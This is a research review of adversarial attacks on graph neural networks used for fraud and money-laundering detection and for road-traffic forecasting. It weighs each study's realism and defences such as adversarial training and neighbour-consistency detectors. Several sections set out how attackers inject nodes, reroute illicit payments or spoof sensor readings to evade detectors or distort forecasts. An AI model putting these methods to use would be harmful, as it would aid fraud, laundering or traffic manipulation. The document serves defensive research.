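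MonTi is a black-box evasion attack that injects new nodes into the graph. The attacker sees the graph and some of the labels, and develops the attack on a surrogate model. MonTi first picks existing nodes near the gang that look useful. It then generates the features and links of all the new nodes at once, so it can vary the number of links per node. Earlier methods mostly added nodes one by one, each with the same number of links.

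The table shows the share of the gangs' fraudulent nodes that each detector missed, before and after the attack. The surrogate was a graph convolutional network (GCN), a basic GNN that takes a weighted average over neighbours. PC-GNN also selects neighbours by a learned similarity, while GAGA, a newer detector, groups them by known labels and distance.

| Detector | Fake news | Yelp reviews | Insurance claims |
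|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48.0% → 88.4% | 29.8% → 55.6% | 16.4% → 18.6% |
| PC-GNN | 55.6% → 89.4% | 59.1% → 94.2% | 16.2% → 19.8% |
| GAGA | 21.7% → 41.3% | 28.0% → 29.6% | 15.7% → 27.3% |

The attack hardly affected CARE-GNN on the insurance claims. The attacker's budget there was much smaller, averaging 130 new links per gang compared with more than 2,000 on the other two graphs. But the smaller budget can't fully explain the result, because the same attack on a plain GCN raised missed claims from 27.7% to 99.5%. The specialised detectors seem to have resisted the attack to some extent on this graph.

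Hiding the detector's type does not reliably protect it. When the surrogate was a CARE-GNN like the detector, the detector missed 26.8% of the fraudulent insurance claims, more than with the GCN surrogate. On Yelp reviews, the attack was much weaker with the CARE-GNN surrogate, and the detector missed 31.9% instead of the 55.6% it missed with the GCN surrogate.

Choi and colleagues also replaced parts of the attack with random choices. On the news graph, giving new articles features copied from random existing ones still raised CARE-GNN's miss rate to 78.2%, and random links with optimised features raised it to 79.6%. An attacker could therefore do most of the damage to CARE-GNN by optimising only the links or only the features. GAGA was more resistant, and its miss rate rose only to 25.7% with copied features.

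The attack raised miss rates more for larger gangs. The researchers measured a gang's size by counting its members and every node directly connected to them. CARE-GNN's miss rate rose from 48.0% to 58.7% for gangs of up to 10 nodes, and from 55.0% to 98.7% for those above 1,000. GAGA's rose from 16.4% to 28.0% for the smaller gangs and from 28.7% to 56.1% for the larger ones. Choi and colleagues conclude that large gangs are the greater threat. However, their budget formula gave the smallest gangs a single new node and the largest at least 50, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a gang's size from that of a bigger budget.

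These budgets are generous. To hide about 12 fake articles, the average gang in the news graph published 52 new ones with 2,356 links. Two articles are linked only if several users tweeted both, so each link would need several cooperating accounts. MonTi also directly sets the 768 numbers that describe each new article, without anyone having to write an article that would produce them.

Even before the attack, the detectors missed 48% or 56% of fake articles, which makes them a poor starting point. These rates partly reflect how the researchers counted, since an article tweeted by many users belongs to many gangs and is counted once for each. The researchers also used no bank data and treated all links as one type. CARE-GNN filters each type separately, so the test may understate what it can do.

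Choi and colleagues suggest that detectors should examine how the neighbourhood around a suspect divides into groups, but they did not test this. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) tests a different defence, which needs no fraud labels and flags nodes whose features do not fit their surroundings. This defence reached an AUC of only 74–79% against three of the four attacks on Yelp reviews, compared with at least 96% on three other graphs, probably because Yelp's fraudulent reviews fit in with their neighbours slightly better than honest reviews do. Members of a gang who deal mainly with one another would also fit their surroundings, so the defence could miss them.

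### Rerouting one payment among many

Like GNNev and RobLight, MonTi has no separate links for repeated payments between the same two accounts. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) attacked GNNs built for multigraphs, which do have such links. In the money-laundering data they used, more than half of the sender-receiver pairs had multiple payments, and these pairs accounted for over 91% of all payments.

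Earlier attacks on graph structure mostly worked on an adjacency matrix, a table with one cell for each pair of accounts. If A has paid B three times, the cell holds a 1 or at best a 3. An attacker can change that number but can't redirect one particular payment to C and leave the other two unchanged. The researchers, at Delft University of Technology, instead used an incidence matrix, which has a row for each account and a column for each payment. Each column has −1 in the sender's row and +1 in the recipient's.

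| Account | Payment 1 | Payment 2 | Payment 2 after rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The budget Δ is the number of payments the attacker may reroute. Rerouting changes only the recipient, while the sender, amount and time stay the same. The attack is white-box. During the search, a payment can go partly to several recipients, much like the relaxation in Bojchevski and Günnemann's certificates. Payment j has a probability p of being rerouted, and each possible new recipient i has a share Q of that probability:

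$$\hat{B}_{ij} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } i \text{ is the sender} \\ 1 - p_j & \text{if } i \text{ is the original recipient} \\ p_j Q_{ji} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At each step, the program adjusts p and Q to do more damage, then corrects the probabilities so that they add up to no more than Δ. It then draws a few dozen graphs at random from these probabilities and keeps the one on which the model performs worst. Even for the smallest laundering dataset, a full table of payments and possible recipients would have about 2.6 trillion cells, so on large graphs the program works on a limited block of payments and recipients and regularly replaces the less useful payments.

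An attack that fools the GNN might still show up in simple statistics. Launderers often send money back and forth between two accounts or around a triangle of three, so a bank could count these short cycles and look for sudden changes. Heijmans and colleagues added a plausibility term that penalises the attack for changing these counts. If each cell of the adjacency matrix A is 1 when at least one payment exists and 0 otherwise, the graph has Tr(A²)/2 cycles of length two and Tr(A³)/3 of length three. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal cells, which in A² and A³ count the routes that end where they began. They stopped at three because longer routes can pass through the same account twice, so the formula would overcount.

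With a small weight on this term, the attack changed the cycle counts much less and lost under one percentage point of its effect. Heavier weights weakened the attack and made it hardly any more plausible. Heijmans and colleagues acknowledge that a bank that monitors other statistics might still notice the tampering.

#### Results on artificial patterns

The first tests used artificial graphs of 8,192 accounts and roughly 49,000 payments. The model had to recognise 11 patterns, including cycles of two to six accounts and "scatter-gather", in which money spreads out from one account and collects in another. It was scored by PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall across all alarm thresholds. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores about the percentage of cases that are positive.

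The average PR-AUC over the 11 patterns fell from 99% to 80% when the attack rerouted 10% of all payments. For cycles of five and six accounts, PR-AUC fell from nearly perfect to below 60%, while it fell much less for scatter-gather patterns. The large drop for long cycles makes sense because rerouting any one payment breaks the cycle.

It also makes the result harder to interpret, because the attack's formula scores the model against the original labels. If rerouting breaks the only five-account cycle an account belonged to, a model that changes its answer for that account is right. Some of the measured damage may therefore be correct responses to a changed graph, which is the problem Gosch and colleagues raised about conventional robustness tests.

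The Delft team then tried adversarial training, in which the program attacks the current version of the model at every training step and the model learns from the attacked graph. The resulting models kept an average PR-AUC of about 88% under the same 10% attack and stayed near 99% on unaltered graphs. Training against attacks on just 0.5% of payments gave most of the benefit. Adversarial training also helped without the plausibility term, with the best adversarially trained model scoring 89% under attack and the normally trained one just under 80%.

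#### Results on simulated laundering

The more realistic tests used IBM's simulated bank transactions. One of the two smaller graphs has 515,088 accounts and 5.1 million payments, of which about one in 1,000 is illicit. The other has 705,907 accounts and 6.9 million payments, of which about one in 2,000 is illicit. The model trained on earlier payments and then had to label each later payment as licit or illicit.

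The attacker could reroute only illicit payments, and only to other criminal accounts, meaning accounts that had sent or received at least one illicit payment. This is much closer to what a launderer can do. It also avoids the problem with labels, because a rerouted payment between two criminal accounts plausibly remains illicit.

Rerouting half of the illicit payments lowered PR-AUC by up to a fifth of its original value, while rerouting at most 5% lowered it by less than 5%. Random rerouting under the same rules lowered it much less, so the choice of payments and recipients matters. In the smaller of the two graphs, 5% of the illicit payments is about 80, and 50% is about 800. A launderer would have to reorganise a large part of the operation to gain much from this attack.

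These figures are for a model in which each node adds up its neighbours' messages. A second model, which combines the messages' mean, minimum, maximum and spread, lost only about 3% on one graph but 24% on the other. The researchers trained one model for each dataset, so it is hard to tell how much of that difference comes from the design and how much from chance in training.

Adversarial training also worked here. Under an attack on 50% of illicit payments, a model trained against attacks on 20% lost only about as much performance as a model without this training lost under random rerouting. Adversarial training changed performance on unaltered data by no more than 1.3 percentage points. If the result holds on real payments, a bank could adopt this defence with little loss of performance.

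The budget percentages in the two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the budget is a share of all payments in the artificial graphs but a share of the illicit payments here. Heijmans and colleagues also ran an unrestricted attack on the IBM data, in which the attacker can reroute anyone's payments to any account.

| Test | Payments the attacker can reroute | A 10% budget |
|---|---|---|
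| Artificial patterns | All | About 4,900 |
| First IBM graph, launderer's own payments | Illicit only | About 160 |
| First IBM graph, unrestricted | All | About 86,000 |

The same "10%" thus allows more than 500 times as many changes in the unrestricted test as in the launderer's test. Across four IBM graphs, the unrestricted attack cut PR-AUC by 39–70%. Rerouting payments at random cut it by 19–64%, so much of the drop required no skill. Heijmans and colleagues call this setting implausible because a launderer can't redirect strangers' salaries.

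Training against the unrestricted attack also lowered PR-AUC on unaltered data more, by 2.0 to 6.5 points. On two of the four graphs, the model trained this way remained worse than the ordinary one until the attack exceeded 2% of all payments. A bank that prepares for an attacker who can do anything may therefore end up with a detector that performs worse against the attackers it will face.

### Lower confidence, same label

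Banks use a detector's confidence as well as its label. Suppose a bank automatically blocks payments that the model classifies as fraudulent with at least 90% confidence, and sends those between 50% and 90% to an analyst. A criminal who can't get the label changed to "honest" can still gain by lowering the model's confidence below 90%, because the payment will then wait for review instead of being blocked.

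Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a calibration attack in *The Confidence Trap*. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. In their fraud example, a criminal links an account to both honest and fraudulent users, and its fraud score drops from 99% to 60%. These figures are illustrative, and the researchers did not measure such a drop on any fraud data.

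Conversely, a model may already classify a criminal as an honest customer, but with low confidence. An attack that adds links to trusted accounts can then raise that confidence until the case no longer reaches an analyst.

A bank that monitors only accuracy would not notice either version, because every label stays the same. The certificates described earlier would not rule them out either, because they prove only that the predicted class can't change. A certificate that protects the rule in the example would have to prove that the fraud score stays above 90%.

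The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. With K classes, the lowest possible confidence in the predicted class is 1/K. An attack that pushes every prediction down to this level without changing any label produces

$$\text{ECE} = \text{accuracy} - \frac{1}{K}$$

For a fraud model with two classes and 97% accuracy, this is 0.47. Dang and colleagues infer that more accurate models are more vulnerable. But the formula assumes that the attack succeeds completely on every node, so it shows only that calibration can worsen more in an accurate model, not that such a model is easier to attack.

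Their experiments used citation networks, product graphs and similar data. The attack was white-box and could change only links that touched the target, a restriction the researchers chose with bank accounts in mind. In one comparison, their method lowered confidence by 36 percentage points, compared with 24 for random changes to the target's links. If fraud graphs behave similarly, a criminal could get much of the effect without knowing anything about the model.

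Expected calibration error (ECE) under the full attack depended heavily on the calibration method. On the Cora citation graph, it was 0.03 for DCGC, which gives more weight to informative links, and 0.12 for the two worst methods. A bank that relies on score bands could run this comparison on its own data before choosing a method.

### What the fraud benchmarks contain

Many new fraud detectors are tested on the same few public graphs. *PREF-Gate* (2026), *Beyond Sparse Supervision* (2026) and *Can LLMs Find Fraudsters?* (2025) all use Amazon, YelpChi and T-Finance. Amazon and YelpChi contain reviews, and only T-Finance contains payments.

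The labels in the Amazon dataset are a rough proxy for fraud. *Can LLMs Find Fraudsters?* explains that a "fraudster" in this dataset is a user with fewer than 20% helpful votes, which would include people who write honest but unhelpful reviews.

The links in YelpChi also differ from payments. *Mitigating Message Imbalance in Fraud Detection with Dual-View Graph Representation Learning* (2025) lists the three rules that create them: two reviews are linked if the same user wrote them, if they cover the same product in the same month, or if they give the same product the same star rating. A new review is therefore linked to every other review that matches it under any of these rules, and the reviewer can't choose among them. Because MonTi chooses each link separately, its attacks on review data may include changes that no reviewer could make.

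T-Finance links two accounts if any transaction between them is recorded. This merges repeated payments into one link, so researchers cannot use the dataset to repeat the Delft attack on individual payments. The average account has more than a thousand neighbours, so results on T-Finance are of little use for judging newly opened accounts, whose scores a few links can change.

Fraud is also far too common in these graphs. *PREF-Gate* gives rates of 14.5% in YelpChi, 6.9% in Amazon and 4.6% in T-Finance, against about 0.1% in the first IBM graph. At YelpChi's rate, the detector in the earlier example of a million payments a day would have a precision of 96% instead of 14%. Tests on YelpChi therefore make false alarms look like a much smaller problem than they are for a bank.

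*PREF-Gate* splits each graph into training and test nodes at random, so the model can train on fraud from the same period as the fraud it is tested on. A bank has to train on past data and detect later fraud. *Beyond Sparse Supervision* adds a private graph of telecom fraud and uses only information available before investigators verified each label. Even so, it warns against treating the result as a test of future use.

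*SEFraud* (2024) uses a graph called ICBC, after the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. A program generated the graph from statistics about the bank's customers and debts, so despite its name, it doesn't contain the bank's records.

### How realistic the attackers are

Several features of these experiments exaggerate what a criminal can do. The Delft attack assumes that the attacker has the parameters of the bank's model, which no ordinary launderer has. The attacker also sees the whole graph for the test period before choosing what to reroute, while a real launderer has to send each payment without knowing which ones will follow. The experiment also treats all the criminal accounts in the data (6,357 in the first IBM graph) as one team, although rival gangs are unlikely to plan their transfers together.

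The rules don't check account balances, either. Suppose A sends €9,000 to B, who passes it on to C. If the attack reroutes the first payment to D, B's payment to C stays in the graph, although B never received the money. A launderer would have to find another €9,000 for B or change the second payment too, which would use up more of the budget.

Neither MonTi nor the Delft program assigns a monetary cost to each change, though each extra mule may want a cut and each new account has to pass the bank's identity checks. Both experiments also test the GNN alone. On WeChat Pay, rules and blacklists stop some users before the graph model scores them, and a bank analyst might question dozens of new accounts appearing around one suspect in the same week. An attack budget in euros, with some chance of losing an account at every step, would be more informative for a bank than one expressed as a percentage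 of edges.

But some of the simplifications favour the bank. The Delft attacker can't split a payment, change its timing or open a new account, all of which real launderers can do. Heijmans and colleagues write that their white-box test sets an upper bound on vulnerability, but that bound can hold only for attackers who make the same kind of changes and search no better than their program. They acknowledge that a model trained against rerouting may remain vulnerable to changes in amounts and times, and they leave new accounts to future work. Each simulated attack also ends after one search, whereas real criminals can try again after every declined payment.

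PR-AUC has another drawback for a bank: it averages over all thresholds, and the bank uses only one or two. If PR-AUC drops by a fifth, the detector could miss many more illicit payments at the bank's threshold, or hardly any more. Heijmans and colleagues recommend measuring missed crime and false alarms separately, with and without an attack. A bank could do this for two candidate models on its own records, limiting the attacker to accounts that one gang could plausibly control. It would then know which model to prefer, though it still couldn't predict how much money it would lose.

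## Attack experiments on road-traffic forecasts

Attack experiments on traffic forecasting mostly alter the readings at the nodes and leave the road graph unchanged. This is because an attacker may be able to make a roadside sensor report the wrong speed, but cannot reroute a freeway as easily as a launderer reroutes payments to attack a payment graph.

In experiments through 2023, training a model on attacked data brought its average error nearly back to normal. However, an average over hundreds of sensors can stay almost unchanged even when the forecast for one road becomes badly wrong.

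### From an hour of readings to a forecast

*Incrementally Improving Graph WaveNet Performance on Traffic Prediction* (McCreery, Shleifer and Chitters, 2019) describes the usual task as predicting the future speed at every sensor in a network from the past hour of readings. Most of the research uses two public datasets. METR-LA covers 207 highway sensors in Los Angeles County, and PEMS-BAY covers 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. Both record a speed every five minutes, so a model receives 12 readings per sensor and predicts the next 12.

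A spatiotemporal GNN combines values along two dimensions, time and the road graph. Most of the attacks below target Graph WaveNet, which Wu, Pan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Graph WaveNet for Deep Spatial-Temporal Graph Modeling*. It alternates two operations. The first slides a short filter along each sensor's readings:

$$h(t) = \sum_{s=0}^{m-1} f(s)\, x(t - d s)$$

Here x is the series of readings, f is the filter with m learned weights, and d is the gap between the values the filter combines. With two weights and a gap of one, the filter compares each reading with the one five minutes earlier, so it can detect a falling speed. Later layers use larger gaps, so the last one covers the whole hour.

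The second is message passing between sensors:

$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{n} P^k X W_k$$

X holds the sensors' current values, and P turns each sensor's value into a weighted average of its neighbours' values. Applying P twice brings in sensors two steps away. The learned weights W determine how much the values at each distance count, starting with the sensor's own value at distance zero. On PEMS-BAY, the resulting forecasts are off by an average of 1.30 mph when predicting 15 minutes ahead and 1.95 mph when predicting an hour ahead.

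A false reading spreads through the same two operations. Suppose five sensors in a row should all read 60 mph, but the middle one reports 24 mph. In this simplified version, each sensor's new value is the unweighted mean of its own value and those of its direct neighbours.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported speed | 60 | 60 | 24 | 60 | 60 |
| After one round | 60 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 60 |
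| After two rounds | 54 | 52 | 48 | 52 | 54 |

After two rounds, one bad sensor has lowered all five values. Its false reading also stays in the model's input for an hour, so if the model makes a new forecast every five minutes, that single reading is used in 12 forecasts.

In *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2021) proved that in a model with L graph layers, a false reading can't affect a forecast more than L steps away in the graph. Most graph-based traffic models have three layers or fewer. When the team attacked one sensor in each of three models, the attack mainly damaged forecasts for that sensor and for sensors one or two steps away.

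Graph WaveNet weakens this protection because it learns a second set of links from the data, to capture relations that the road map misses. The formula for those links gives every pair of sensors at least a small positive weight. In principle, a false reading can therefore affect any forecast in the network, though it should usually have the most effect on forecasts near the sensor that reported it.

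### Attacks on the network average, 2021–2023

Zhu and colleagues used a black-box attack. Their program shifts the chosen readings randomly up or down, runs the model, shifts them the opposite way, and runs it again. The difference between the two forecasts shows roughly which changes lower the predicted speeds. The program repeats this up to 30,000 times, for a total of up to 60,000 model runs on one snapshot of traffic. A map service is unlikely to allow an outsider that many runs before the next readings arrive, so a real attacker would probably have to develop the attack on a surrogate model.

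In this attack, each sensor or road uses up part of the budget according to how many links it has, so a budget of 50 covers three or four average sensors in the Los Angeles data but 25 average roads in the Hong Kong data. Zhu and colleagues found Hong Kong's forecasts more vulnerable and suggested that its rapidly changing traffic might be the reason. The attacker could also target more roads there, which may explain at least part of the difference.

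In *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021) of McGill University altered the readings of only one sensor. An attacker can't know future speeds, so their program pushes forecasts toward the opposite of current conditions, such as free-flowing traffic where there is now a jam. It also searches for the sensor that disturbs the most forecasts. With changes to that sensor's readings limited to 15 km/h, the average percentage error of three forecasting models rose by 15–17% of its original value. At roughly a tenth of the 200 sensors, the error rose by more than 30%. Attacking the sensor with the most links instead raised the average error by only about 5%.

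Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022) later tested much larger attacks in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, altering a tenth of the sensors and letting each reading move by up to half of the full range of speeds. On PEMS-BAY, Graph WaveNet's average error rose from 1.98 to 6.13 mph, an increase of 211% over the original error. The paper reports this as a degradation of 67.8% because it divides the increase by the error under attack. The paper also reports a "local" error, which is still an average over every sensor, not the error on one road.

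The same paper proves an upper bound on the damage. If Z and Z′ are the model's outputs before and after the attack, then

$$\|Z - Z'\|^2 \le (\lambda \beta C)^{2L}\, \varepsilon^2 \eta$$

where η is the number of altered sensors, ε limits the change at each, C is the largest number of neighbours any sensor has, and L is the number of layers. The factors λ and β depend on the model's weights and activation function. If λβ is 1, C is 10 and L is 3, altering 32 sensors by up to 0.5 gives a bound of 8 million. Speeds in this experiment run from 0 to 1, so the squared differences between two sensible forecasts for 325 sensors and 12 intervals can add up to at most 3,900. With values like these, the bound is far too loose to serve as a robustness certificate.

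Adversarial training worked better. *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training* (Liu, Zhang and Liu, 2023) introduces a version called RDAT, which attacks a tenth of the sensors in each training round. A second network selects the sensors and is rewarded when its selection increases the forecaster's error more than a simpler method's would. Because the attacked sensors keep changing, the forecaster can lose its resistance to earlier attacks. To counter this, RDAT also keeps the forecaster's predictions on attacked data close to those its previous version made on clean data.

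The team tested the result with a fifth of the sensors altered. The table gives average errors on PEMS-BAY in mph and their range across five ways of choosing the sensors.

| Training of Graph WaveNet | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.78 | 6.42–7.82 |
| Standard adversarial training | 1.89 | 2.18–2.23 |
| RDAT | 1.80 | 2.02–2.09 |

Standard adversarial training had already removed most of the damage, and RDAT removed a little more. On a second dataset, PEMS-D4, which records vehicle counts instead of speeds, RDAT raised the forecast error in normal conditions from 22.4 to 24.4 vehicles. That seems a small loss of accuracy for a model that withstands the corruption of one sensor in five. But all these figures are averages over the whole network, so they could hide larger errors on the particular Bay Area roads that an attacker would probably target.

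### An attacker who wants one road

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (Zhang, 2026) starts from goals an attacker might have. For example, a business might want drivers to pass its door, or a thief might want a delivery van to take a quieter street. The paper's threat model has five parts, which the table compares with typical earlier tests.

| | Typical earlier test | Zhang's attacker |
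|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Often has the model | Trains a surrogate on public data |
| Control | 10–20% of sensors | A few sensors |
| View of traffic | All sensors | Some sensors, with the rest estimated |
| Goal | Raise the network's average error | Change the forecast for one route |
| False readings | Limited to a fixed maximum change | Any speed the sensor could report, if it fits its surroundings |

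Zhang slightly overstates the contrast. The McGill attack used only one sensor, and Zhang lists the attack by Zhu and colleagues as white-box although it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The change of goal is the more important difference.

The last row of the table also departs from earlier work, which limits each change. That limit makes sense for photographs, where an attacker wants the alteration to be invisible, but someone who controls a road sensor can report any speed. Many sensors are wire loops under the road surface, and Zhang cites research showing that electromagnetic interference can make a loop register a vehicle that isn't there or miss one that is. An operator would easily reject an absurd reading, so the attacker wants one that looks like the start of a real jam.

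To find such readings, Zhang's program looks for the change δ that minimises

$$\sum_{i \in S_t} \ell\left(f(X+\delta)_i,\, y^{\text{jam}}\right) + \lambda_1 \|\delta\|_1 + \lambda_2 R_{\text{sp}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{tm}}$$

The first term falls as the forecasts for the target sensors, S_t, approach the speed of an invented jam. The second discourages unnecessary changes. R_sp adds up the gaps between each sensor's reading and the average of its neighbours. R_tm adds up sudden changes over time, using the expression

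$$\left|x_t - 2x_{t-1} + x_{t-2}\right|$$

A gradual slowdown from 68 to 64 to 60 mph scores 0 on this expression, while a sudden drop (68, 68, 40) scores 28. The program therefore favours slowdowns that are gradual and spread across neighbouring sensors.

### Damage to five forecasters

Zhang attacked five forecasters on PEMS-BAY, METR-LA and PEMS-D4, always targeting a corridor of five connected sensors. Without an attack, all five forecasters had an error of about 2 mph on the PEMS-BAY corridor. The next table gives their errors in mph on the same corridor under the congestion-shaped attack.

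| Forecaster | No defence | RDAT | Trained on this attack | With detector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| STGCN | 47.3 | 45.5 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| DCRNN | 56.5 | 48.7 | 17.2 | 15.0 |
| STTN | 40.2 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| STAGGCN | 76.4 | 72.0 | 34.2 | 27.1 |

In a separate experiment in the same paper, Graph WaveNet's error without an attack was 1.9 mph. The attack raised the error to 41.1 mph, and RDAT reduced it by only 1.4 mph. Training on the congestion-shaped attack itself reduced the error far more, but it was still more than seven times the error without an attack.

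Zhang concludes that adversarial training protects only against the kind of attack used in training. The full results mostly support this. In five of the 15 combinations of forecaster and dataset, RDAT did worse than no defence at all. But it halved STTN's error on PEMS-BAY, and on PEMS-D4 it protected STTN better than any other defence tested, including Zhang's own.

It is less clear why the new attack does so much damage. An attack on the same kind of corridor with a fixed limit on each change raised Graph WaveNet's error to only 6.1 mph. Zhang argues that older defences fail because the new attack resembles real congestion. But the new attack also has no fixed limit on the size of its changes, runs for 40 steps instead of 30, and alters the sensors next to the corridor as well as the five inside it. PEMS-BAY sensors have an average of about seven links, so the attacker may control considerably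 more than five sensors. Varying these factors one at a time would show how much the resemblance to real congestion contributes.

Some of the errors are also too large to produce believable traffic speeds. Cars in the paper's case study were moving at about 68 mph. At that speed, STAGGCN's average error of 76.4 mph would require a forecast below zero or above 140 mph. A service that rejected impossible speeds would have weakened that attack. Graph WaveNet's error of 41.1 mph is more worrying because a forecast that far below 68 mph would look like an ordinary traffic jam.

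Zhang used white-box attacks for the table to test the defences against the strongest attacker, although this breaks the first rule of Zhang's threat model. In separate tests, attacks developed on a different type of forecaster also raised the corridor's error in every combination, but by less. Keeping secret which sensors matter offers little protection, since choosing sensors by their number of links on the public road map worked about as well as choosing them with a surrogate. This is compatible with the McGill result. A well-connected sensor may be a poor place from which to disrupt a whole city, but the attacker here mostly wants to change the forecasts for the attacked sensors themselves.

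### Why the average hides the attack

If the attack affects only five of the 325 sensors on PEMS-BAY, and the error at each rises by 39 mph, the network's average error rises by

$$\frac{5 \times 39}{325} = 0.6 \text{ mph}$$

An average error of about 2 mph would rise to 2.6 mph, which an operator could easily attribute to a bad rush hour. But the average error at the five sensors has risen about twentyfold.

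Zhang writes that the network-wide error "barely moves" but gives no figure. The calculation above assumes that forecasts outside the corridor stay accurate. If 15 neighbouring forecasts were equally wrong, the average error would rise by 2.4 mph, more than doubling it. The paper should have reported how far the damage spreads, because the change in the average depends on it.

In an experiment, researchers know the true speeds, so tracking forecast errors for each short stretch of road would reveal the attack. This is harder for a traffic operator because the speeds used to check the forecast come from the same sensors the attacker manipulates. If the attacker keeps those sensors reporting a slowdown, the false forecast will look more accurate than it was. The operator would need independent data, such as speeds from phones or cameras, to check it.

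A case study on PEMS-BAY shows how a small lie becomes a large forecasting error. The attack lowered the reported speed on a corridor from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, while traffic was really moving at 68.1. Graph WaveNet presumably took this for the start of a jam and forecast 31 mph. For a five-mile trip, the forecasts imply these times:

| Speed used | mph | Trip time |
|---|---|---|
| True speed | 68.1 | 4.4 minutes |
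| Forecast with no defence | 31 | 9.7 minutes |
| Forecast after training on this attack | 53.9 | 5.6 minutes |
| Forecast with detector added | 60.3 | 5.0 minutes |

If another route took six minutes, a navigation app using the undefended forecast would send drivers that way, adding more than a minute and a half to each trip. With either defence, the app would keep them on the freeway. The attack makes the predicted trip 120% longer when the model has no defence. Zhang reports an increase of 26%, but that figure is for the model trained on the attack.

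### Checking readings against their neighbours

Zhang's defence, VetTraffic, tries to tell a false reading from the first sign of a real jam. It adds a small GNN, the detector, which compares each reading with its surroundings using two differences, called residuals:

$$r_{\text{out}} = X - P_{\text{out}}X \qquad r_{\text{in}} = X - P_{\text{in}}X$$

P_out averages the speeds at neighbouring sensors downstream, and P_in averages those upstream. If a sensor reports 50 mph while traffic averages 66 mph downstream and 64 mph upstream, its residuals, the differences from those averages, are −16 and −14. In a real jam, with averages of 48 mph downstream and 54 mph upstream, they would be only +2 and −4. The detector also measures how abruptly the speed changes over time, and gives each sensor a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

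VetTraffic feeds the suspicion scores, the neighbours' average and the residuals to the forecaster as additional input, through a small network called an adapter. It keeps the suspicious readings because replacing them with the neighbours' average would fail if the attacker had altered the neighbours too. The forecaster has already been trained on the congestion-shaped attack, and its weights stay fixed while the detector and adapter are trained. The adapter initially has no effect, so the combined model starts with the same forecasts as the forecaster alone.

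In these tests, the detector separated attacks from slow traffic almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.996. Zhang took the slowest quarter of unaltered readings, and the detector flagged 0% of them, compared with 62–100% of attacked ones. This is plausibly because a real slowdown extends along the road in the direction the traffic dynamics require, while an attacker who controls only a few sensors creates a mismatch where the altered stretch ends. In the case study, the false readings were well below what the sensors up and down the road implied. The attacker's effort to avoid sudden jumps also made them too smooth, which was another sign of tampering.

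But the slowest quarter of readings is probably mostly ordinary rush hours, which the detector has seen many times in training. A crash that stops traffic within a minute would be a harder test. Zhang concedes that the detector could flag a genuine event that resembles an attack. PEMS-BAY produces 93,600 readings a day, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which rounds to zero, would mean about 94 false alarms a day.

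### Where the detector fails

The detector lowered the error in 13 of the 15 combinations, compared with training on the attack alone. Both exceptions were on METR-LA, which Zhang describes as the noisiest of the three graphs. A false reading is hard to spot if nearby sensors often disagree in normal traffic. STGCN's error there stayed at 26.4 mph, and STTN's rose from 20.9 to 21.8 because the attacker exploited the adapter. Even where the detector helped on METR-LA, the error often remained high. Graph WaveNet's fell from 30.5 mph with no defence to 26.6 with the full defence.

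The improvement on PEMS-BAY also depends on what the attacker knows and how long the attack runs. When the attacker also tried to keep the suspicion scores low, Graph WaveNet's error rose from 11.9 to 13.6 mph. Training on the attack without a detector gave an error of 14.2 mph, so most of the detector's benefit was lost. Apparently in the same setting, extending the attack from 10 to 80 steps raised the error with the detector from 5.1 to 23.8 mph. The 11.9 mph in the main results is for a 40-step attack, which a patient attacker could extend.

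Attacking a wider area also weakened both defences. For STGCN on PEMS-BAY, extending the attack from sensors one step outside the corridor to those three steps outside raised the error from 13.7 to 34.8 mph without the detector, and from 12.6 to 32.8 mph with it. Zhang presents this experiment as evidence that detection generalises to unfamiliar attacks. The error was still lower with the detector, but 32.8 mph is enough to make a clear freeway look jammed in the forecast. An attacker is also less likely to control that many sensors.

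*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* is a single-author preprint dated 31 July 2026, and it reports repeated runs for only three of the 15 combinations. Its basic point about averages is arithmetic and doesn't depend on those runs, but the size of the detector's advantage does. Other researchers should check that size before anyone relies on it.

None of these experiments changes the road graph. Liu and colleagues (2022) treated the links as part of the model, Liu and colleagues (2023) left out changes to the graph because false readings can do more damage, and Zhang also excludes such changes. The results therefore don't show what happens if someone tampers with the map data, or if a model like Baidu's derives its links from readings that an attacker has falsified. The experiments also don't test a system like Google's, which combines recent speeds with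 averages from the past 17 weeks. Those averages might make the model less sensitive to a sudden false jam, but could equally make it slower to detect a real one.

### What a false forecast can do to a fleet

Zhu and colleagues warn that a group of ride-hailing drivers could report false positions and speeds to distort the company's traffic forecasts, win more orders and keep roads emptier for themselves. They would not have to hack a road sensor to do this. An artist faked a jam on Google Maps using only a handcart of phones.

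A robotaxi company that relies on the same kind of forecast faces the same risk, and the mistake is less likely to be noticed. A driver who can see that the freeway is clear may ignore the app, but a fleet's routing software could send every car around the false jam. If 200 cars each lose three minutes, the fleet loses ten hours of driving time, and the detour may create a real jam on the smaller road. A broken sensor could cause the same detour by accident, but an attacker could also use a false jam to steer cars past a chosen place, for example to stop a particular passenger or delivery.

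A false traffic forecast can't directly make a car fail to detect a pedestrian, because braking and steering rely on motion prediction. If the forecast puts freeway traffic at 31 mph, the car should still measure the distance to the car in front and follow it at a safe speed. This is true only if the developer keeps the two systems separate, for example by never letting a traffic forecast set the car's target speed.

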